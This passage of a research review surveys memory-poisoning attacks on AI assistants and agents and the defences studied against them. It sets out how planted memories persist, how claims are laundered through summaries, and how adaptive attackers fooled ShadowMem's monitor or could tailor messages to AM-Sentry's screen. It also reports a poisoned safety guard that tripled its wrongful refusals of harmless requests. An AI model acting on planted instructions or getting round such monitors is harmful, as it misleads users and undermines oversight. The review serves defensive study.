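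Yang and colleagues grouped the later tasks in these sequences by their distance from the poisoned session. Per-task reach on A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora was lower from the thirty-first session onward than in the first ten, but on Letta it stayed at about 15%. Letta's searches also kept returning poison for more than half of the tasks, which fits with its core memory, where poison doesn't compete with newer entries in a search.

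The four declines may partly reflect which sequences are long. Every sequence contributes tasks at short distances, but only six of the 31 have more than 31 sessions, so the last group comes only from those six. If their tasks were harder for the attacker, reach would appear to fall even if the poison stayed equally effective. Comparing early and late tasks within the same six sequences would remove this problem.

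Huang and colleagues kept the later task the same and varied only the number of harmless interactions before it. They tested four kinds of task on each of their two agents, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The rates for all eight combinations of task and agent were lower after five harmless interactions than after none, and the average fell from 80% to 67%. If rises and falls had been equally likely, all eight would fall by chance about once in 256 experiments. Most of the falls were small. The largest were from 87% to 50% for forms in Claude Code and from 37% to 10% for email in OpenClaw. The researchers still concluded that there was no consistent decay, because the rates sometimes rose between measurements and several remained high.

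*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) reports an increase. It tested image-based attacks on agents with long-term memory, with zero, three or six harmless turns between the poison and the question. On the memory system UniversalRAG, the rate for one version of the attack went from 45% to 50% to 75%, and the rate for another went from 65% to 45% to 75%. The paper explains that the added turns concerned other subjects, so fewer recent items competed with the poison when the question came. On the other system, NGMemory, the search retrieved the poison nearly every time at all three delays. Six turns is a very short delay compared with MemoryDojo's sequences. The published rates are also all multiples of five percentage points, so each may rest on as few as twenty trials.

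The MemoryDojo results are therefore the best available evidence on long periods, and they show no growth in per-task reach. If copies kept making the agent more obedient, reach should have risen with distance on at least some systems. A drop in retrieval could have hidden some strengthening on the four systems where reach declined, but Letta's searches kept returning the poison and Letta's rate stayed level.

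### Harmless memories that crowd out the poison

The experiments so far started with an empty memory, which is realistic for a new user but not for someone who has used an assistant for a year. To test a fuller memory, Yang and colleagues loaded 38 to 62 recorded conversations before the first task, then ran the same mixed sequences. The table compares the results with and without this history.

| Memory system | Later tasks for which the search returned poison | Per-task reach | Sequence reach |
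|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The history hardly changed how often the systems saved the poison, but mostly kept them from retrieving it. When A-MEM and Memora did retrieve it, the agent acted on it about 12% of the time, the same as without the history. In the hospital tests by Sunil and colleagues, by contrast, true records also seemed to weaken the poison that reached the prompt. Those records were about the same patient as the false ones and could contradict them. The conversations in MemoryDojo were about topics such as which documentaries to watch, so they could displace the poison in the search results but gave the agent no reason to doubt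 it.

When the poison arrived late, Letta went from the highest per-task reach to none. It still saved the poison in 96% of runs, but Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affected what it promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new material. If so, the same feature that kept the poison in view when it arrived first would have excluded it here.

A second experiment supports this. When the poison arrived halfway through a single-domain sequence instead of at the start, Letta's per-task reach fell from 46.3% to 6.7%. Reach fell less on A-MEM (44.0% to 31.9%), Memora (29.8% to 23.4%) and Graphiti (9.3% to 4.5%), and rose on Mem0 (21.0% to 25.0%). The later tasks differed between the two versions, so small differences mean little, but the change on Letta is too large to dismiss. An attack on a Letta agent in its first week may be much more dangerous than the same attack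 a few months later.

PipePoison was built to compete with other memories, and adding more of them to the store weakened it less. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of harmless memories from 100 to 3,000, the change did not affect writing to memory, and the largest drop in retrieval was from 99% to 77%. The number of entries a search returned had a larger effect. PipePoison succeeded 67% to 73% of the time when the search returned five entries and 34% to 39% of the time when it returned one.

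### Successes that come in clusters

With the added history, Memora's per-task reach was only 5.3%, but its sequence reach was 45.2%. Each of the 31 sequences ran four times, once for each of the attacker's aims. The agent carried out the aim on about 138 of some 2,600 later tasks, and those 138 were spread across 56 of the 124 runs. A company that counted only corrupted tasks would therefore consider the attack fairly rare, even though it affected nearly half the runs.

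A figure of 45% can look like evidence that the danger builds up from session to session. It is in fact lower than repeated independent chances would give. The sequences have about 21 later tasks on average, so the formula for at least one success gives

1 − (1 − 0.053)^21 ≈ 0.68.

Part of the gap between 68% and 45% comes from using an average length. At this rate, a sequence with four later tasks has only a 20% chance of at least one success, while one with 59 has a 96% chance. Because the chance can't exceed 100%, long sequences raise the average less than short ones lower it. Applying the formula to each sequence's actual length and averaging the results gives about 59%.

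The other 14 percentage points come from successes clustering in the same runs. Affected runs had about 2.5 successes each, compared with about 1.9 if the chances had been independent, and more runs than expected had none. The clustering was extreme for Letta, which had a per-task reach of 15.3% and a sequence reach of 16.7% with plain poison in the single-domain sequences. Independent chances at that rate would have affected about 65% of the sequences. The attack failed completely in five out of six runs, and in the rest the agent carried out the attacker's aim on nearly every later task.

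The clustering could come from compounding, where one success leaves behind copies that make the next more likely. It could also occur if some runs were vulnerable from the start, either because the poison had been saved in a prominent place or because the agent was more willing to recommend a hotel than to send money. The totals are consistent with both explanations, but Letta's steady rate over the mixed sequences favours the second.

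## Defences for assistants that keep memories

A planted memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it and acts on it, so developers can try to stop it at any of these steps. An attack's overall success rate is the product of its success rates at the three steps, which means that several imperfect defences can together give good protection unless the same attacks get past all of them. If the defences fail, someone has to find the entry and undo its effects.

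### Screening what the assistant saves

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), at New Mexico State University, developed both GhostWriter, one of the attacks in Zang and colleagues' comparison, and a defence against it. Their paper, *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describes an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. The attacker sends one message, which might claim that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant saves the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the email goes to the attacker.

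Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each assistant had processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations. The assistants saved about 98% of the poisoned messages, and the attack took effect about 60% of the time. The 60% figure seems to cover only poison that a search had returned, so the success rate across all attempts may be somewhat lower. The 98% figure is specific to these agents, most of which saved everything they read. Zang and colleagues measured less than half that rate with other memory systems.

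Filters built for prompt injection did badly on politely worded messages. DataFilter caught nothing. PromptArmor caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as false facts or requests. This gap is wider than the one Dash and colleagues found with the same detector.

The defence, AM-Sentry, assesses where each candidate memory came from, what kind of statement it is and whether it will be useful. It offers three saving policies. The loosest has a language model decide whether the memory is worth keeping. In the middle policy, the model scores the memory from 0 to 1 on usefulness (u), reliability (r), origin (o) and type (t), and ordinary code then calculates

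U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o).

The system saves the memory if U is above 0.4 and V, the measure of risk, is below 0.6. The suggested origin scores are 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown one. The type scores are 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for a contact detail and 0 for a fact.

With these scores, a false email address from an untrusted sender has a risk of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and a false fact has a risk of zero no matter who sent it. Even a new workflow from an untrusted sender scores 0.56, just under the limit. This may explain why the middle policy saved at least 70% of the poisoned messages on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

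The strictest policy screens each memory with seven questions, such as whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. The policy rejects outright anything the model classifies as able to redirect messages, leak information or allow unauthorised actions. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker's text manipulated the first. This policy let an average of 15% of the poison into memory with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the detailed format poorly.

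AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval. A model discards any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, give orders or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With this screen and the strictest saving policy, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average, or 20% on Llama. The screen also offset most of the weakness of the looser policies, which then performed similarly to each other.

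The loss of usefulness was small. On the A-Mem memory system, the similarity between the assistant's answers and the reference answers fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, except with Llama, which rejected many legitimate memories. ExpeL, which stores past actions as examples, also did worse under stricter policies. Torres and colleagues measured usefulness on their own simulated week and did not report separate results for genuine changes announced by outsiders. Such changes, like a client's new address, could fail the same question as fake ones.

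They chose the formulas' weights by intuition and tested the defence only against attackers who did not know about it. An attacker who knew the seven questions could write a message to satisfy them, so the 12% applies only to attackers who don't tailor their messages this way.

### A false statement with nothing suspicious in it

Some poison contains nothing for a screen to detect. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plain false statements in the memory of Aegis, a system that his own company develops. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false statement gave the number as 15. Each false statement appeared in three different conversations, with no instructions, trigger words or wording tuned to the search.

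Aegis screens every new memory in four stages. In a separate test, it caught 83% of hidden instructions but rejected none of the 360 false memories. These made up 1.2% of the stored material, yet accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. One false memory gave the wrong number of playlists, which the screen could have rejected only if it had access to the correct number. Checks on single entries also missed many of the claims in the *MemPoison* benchmark that were split across entries or lay dormant.

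Karunanidhi measured how many questions the assistant still answered correctly. An attack success rate would not have counted cases where poison displaced the true memory but the assistant did not repeat the false answer. It also would not have shown that one of the defence settings he tested blocked the poison by making the memory useless.

### Trusting some sources more than others

Aegis also labels each memory by the channel through which it arrived. It treats the user's messages as trusted and web pages, tool results and other agents' messages as untrusted. When it searches, it ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust in their source:

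score = w_s × similarity + w_p × trust.

An untrusted memory can still rank first if its lead in similarity outweighs its trust penalty. With the weights Aegis shipped, a lead of 0.175 was enough. False statements phrased like the expected questions had a lead of 0.32, and the ranking had no measurable effect on accuracy.

Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted memory needed a lead of about 0.54. In a collection where most untrusted material was harmless, this raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But in another collection, where the true answers had come from untrusted sources, the heavier penalty excluded all untrusted material. The search returned none of the supporting evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

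He proposes limiting how many retrieved entries can come from untrusted sources, and reserving some places for those entries, instead of lowering their scores. He has not built this. It would keep some outside information available, but a false claim that closely matches the query could still take one of the places.

A label also doesn't show whether a claim is true. A stranger's web page may give the right return period, while a message from a colleague may repeat a false rumour or come from an attacker who has taken over the account. AM-Sentry's middle policy would give the hidden requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons a risk of zero, because they arrive as the user's own messages.

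### Memories that inform a decision without settling it

An assistant can also consider retrieved memories when making a decision without being bound by them. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a safety guard, a program that decides whether a language model should answer a request. The guard keeps a memory of past attempts to trick the model. Each entry describes when to block a type of request and when to allow a similar harmless one. After the guard searches its memory, one model call discards entries that don't apply, and another makes the decision using the rest as background.

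Choi and colleagues poisoned this memory with some entries that described harmless requests as dangerous, to make the guard refuse them, and others that described dangerous requests as harmless. One attacker could only influence the feedback the guard learned from, while a stronger one wrote entries directly into memory. The table shows the results at a 20% poisoning rate.

| Aim of the poison | Clean memory | Planted through feedback | Written directly | Written directly, low weight in search |
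|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests (share refused) | 10.8% | 15.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |
| Allow harmful requests (share allowed) | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The guard never allowed more than 2.5% of harmful requests. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the guard treating memories as background, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it treated the other poisoned entries the same way and its wrongful refusals tripled. It may be easier to make a safety guard more cautious than less cautious. Choi and colleagues did not test a version in which memories override the guard's judgement, which would show how much the design contributes.

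In the last column, the search gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight. It returned no poisoned entries, and refusals went back to normal. Like Aegis's heavier penalty, the low weight in effect excluded untrusted material. This did little harm here because the useful entries had full weight, but it would do much more harm to an assistant that learns mostly from unvetted emails and web pages.

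These results are only indirect evidence about personal assistants. The guard only decides whether to allow or refuse, while an assistant must also recall facts it may have no other way of knowing. If its only record of a supplier's bank details is false, treating that record as background doesn't supply the right ones. Choi and colleagues also exclude attackers who know the guard's instructions and write entries to exploit them.

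### Labels that survive a summary

Any defence based on sources depends on the assistant keeping the source label when it rewrites a text. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a stranger's page about returns and saves a short note in its own words. If the system labels the note as the assistant's own work, the stranger's claim gains authority without being checked. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes two other forms. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or an attacker may plant several copies of a claim so that it appears to have independent support.

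To prevent this, Louck's defence records a text's origin when it arrives and passes the lowest level of trust on to everything derived from it. If D(x) is the trust in a memory x, and τ is any rewriting, repetition or copying that an attacker can bring about, then

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x).

A summary of a trusted policy and an untrusted web page is untrusted because one of its sources is, however reliable it sounds. The assistant can read the summary but can't rely on it alone to justify a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data. Such an action needs either the user's approval or support from two independent trusted sources.

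Louck compared this rule with other defences on eight models. The content check assesses a memory by its text. Lineage tracking traces a memory back to its source later, but can lose the link once the assistant has reworded the memory. The last column shows how often the assistant acted, without asking first, on legitimate information that came from an untrusted source and had no other support.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Acts on unsupported legitimate information |
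|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content check | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Label fixed at origin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for Louck's defence follow almost directly from its rule. If every label is correct and no untrusted claim can cause an action without approval, an untrusted claim can't trick the assistant into acting. The practical questions are whether a system can keep the labels correct and how much the rule interferes with ordinary work.

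Louck tested the defence on the Mem0 memory system. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, so Louck kept the labels in a separate record that the rewriting could not change. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without the defence and in none with it, and the assistant carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. In the main scenarios, removing the ways for an untrusted claim to gain approval cut task success from 96% to 77%, which shows that many legitimate tasks depended on outside information.

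Louck's guarantee assumes that the system identifies each channel correctly. It does not cover false answers, which remained common with every defence he tested. The shop's assistant could still tell a customer the wrong return period, even if it could no longer issue a refund on that basis. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar system that stores each memory's source and history of changes, and checks them against the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email.

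### Asking the user before acting

User approval gives little protection if a vague "yes" is enough, as it was in Rehberger's attack on Gemini. Louck therefore ties each approval to one exact action, including the tool, the recipient and the amount. The approval works once, and any later change to these details cancels it. An assistant could treat new memories the same way by showing the user the exact text before saving it.

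Asking the user to approve an action still relies on the user to notice what is wrong. A finance clerk may approve a payment to a false account number because she has no other record of the right one, and someone who sees twenty requests a day may stop reading them. Louck's experiments used scripted scenarios, so they don't show how often real users would catch a false detail. Limiting requests to payments, data transfers and other consequential actions would at least reduce their number.

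### Watching a whole task

A single action can look harmless when the steps before it were not. ShadowMem, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keeps a second memory for safety alongside the agent's own. Before each action, a small model updates this shadow memory with what the user asked for and anything suspicious so far:

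m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1}),

where m_t is the shadow memory at step t and s_{t−1} is the previous step. The same model then judges the proposed action in light of m_t, and blocks it if it seems dangerous. The agent never reads the shadow memory. If an agent finds a confidential file, looks up an outsider's address and then prepares to email the file, the shadow memory connects the three steps.

In one test, a malicious user led the agent through a chain of harmless-looking actions. ShadowMem reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. A trained judge without the shadow memory let 16.7% of attacks through and allowed only 77.8% of harmless tasks. Another test used instructions hidden in several successive tool results. These attacks succeeded 93% to 98% of the time on three undefended models and never with ShadowMem. The defence lowered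 performance on ordinary tasks by less than three percentage points.

The developers trained ShadowMem on other examples of these attacks, so the tests don't show how well it handles new kinds of attack. An existing defence, IPIGuard, also kept the success rate of hidden instructions below 4%, though it reduced usefulness more than ShadowMem did on two of the three models.

Unlike AM-Sentry, ShadowMem has been tested against attackers who know how it works. Instructions aimed at both its memory and its judge succeeded 12.5% of the time. The rate reached 25% when the attacker could also read its notes and reasons and used a strong model to revise each attempt. In one such case, the request included innocent explanations for every suspicious fact the shadow memory was about to record, and nothing in the task could disprove them. The published rates are multiples of 1/24, so the rise from 8.3%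 to 25% may represent only four more successful attacks.

ShadowMem works within one task, and memory poisoning is outside its stated scope. A claim saved in March and used in June would appear as an ordinary memory with no suspicious history. An operator could perhaps keep ShadowMem's safety notes between sessions, but an attacker might then try to poison those too. Before training, ShadowMem's model copied an attacker's false claim of prior approval into its notes as fact.

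### When someone finds the false memory

The obvious remedy for a poisoned entry is to correct or delete it. Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it, so that developers can see what the memory used to contain. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such entries still affect what an assistant does. They gave five memory systems an old policy that permitted something harmful and a new one that forbade it. All the entries came from the system's owner, so the experiment tests correction rather than an attack.

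When the researchers marked the old policy as invalid themselves, Graphiti still returned it and ranked it above the new policy, as did Mem0 with its default filter off. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text did not indicate which fact was outdated. Filtering out invalid entries before the model saw them lowered the rate to zero.

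However, a filter works only if the system marks the right entry. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change in ordinary text, as a user correcting an assistant might, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, Zep marked it in six, and the other three systems never marked it. Zep doesn't show applications which entries it has marked, so they can't filter them out. Agents using Zep took the unsafe action in 364 of 810 trials.

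Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks retrieved entries for contradictions and withholds the older one. It prevented every unsafe action on Mem0 after a change in ordinary text, but on Zep it reduced them only to 315. Across all the configurations in this test, it also withheld 22 of 132 current entries. An early version used the order of the search results to estimate which entry was older. On one system, that version kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, raising the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%.

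A rule that prefers the newest entry could also help an attacker. A false memory written as an update, like the documents in MONOLOGUE and *ToxicRAG*, would be newer than the fact it contradicts, so the guard could withhold that fact. The guard would need to check each entry's source as well as its date, so that an untrusted update could not replace a trusted entry without confirmation.

### Finding the copies

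Deleting the original entry leaves behind any copies the assistant has already written, and agents wrote such copies on all five systems in MemoryDojo. To find the copies, an operator needs a record of which documents and memories were in the model's input when it wrote each entry. The software has to make this record at the time, because Louck's tests show that working out an entry's origin afterwards can fail.

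Such a record may point to too many entries. A-MEM, for instance, returned poison for most later tasks in MemoryDojo's single-domain sequences. If an operator deleted every note from those sessions, almost nothing written since the attack would remain. Deleting only the notes that repeat the false claim would save more of them, but could miss a paraphrase or a conclusion based on it. A system that keeps its original session records could instead rebuild the affected notes without the poisoned text. That would take longer, and the sessions might still contain replies based on the false claim.

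Rollback avoids this sorting by restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack, but it erases everything legitimate the assistant has learned since. It also requires knowing when the attack happened, which may be difficult if the poison lay dormant for months. Torres and colleagues restored a clean memory before each GhostWriter scenario, but only to keep their trials separate. They did not test rollback as a remedy or measure what a user would lose.

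A restored memory can also become poisoned again. If the attacker's email is still in the inbox, the assistant may read it and save its claim again. Old task records could also bring the claim back, like the faulty rules that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou studied. A clean-up therefore has to cover source documents, task records and any files the assistant copied the claim into.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a less drastic repair called DREAM. Because poison can be closely mixed with useful knowledge, DREAM gradually weakens suspicious memories and strengthens those that appear benign. The paper reports significant robustness against attacks such as MINJA. With gradual weakening, a wrongly suspected memory may recover, but a false one could keep causing harm while it fades.

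Giving memories an expiry date limits the damage from poison that nobody finds. The closest evidence comes from Zang and colleagues' test of a system that ranked older memories lower. The ranking weakened PipePoison but did not stop it. A fixed expiry date would remove the original entry, but a copy written the day before could get a later date. To prevent that, each copy would have to inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources, as Louck's labels inherit the lowest level of trust.
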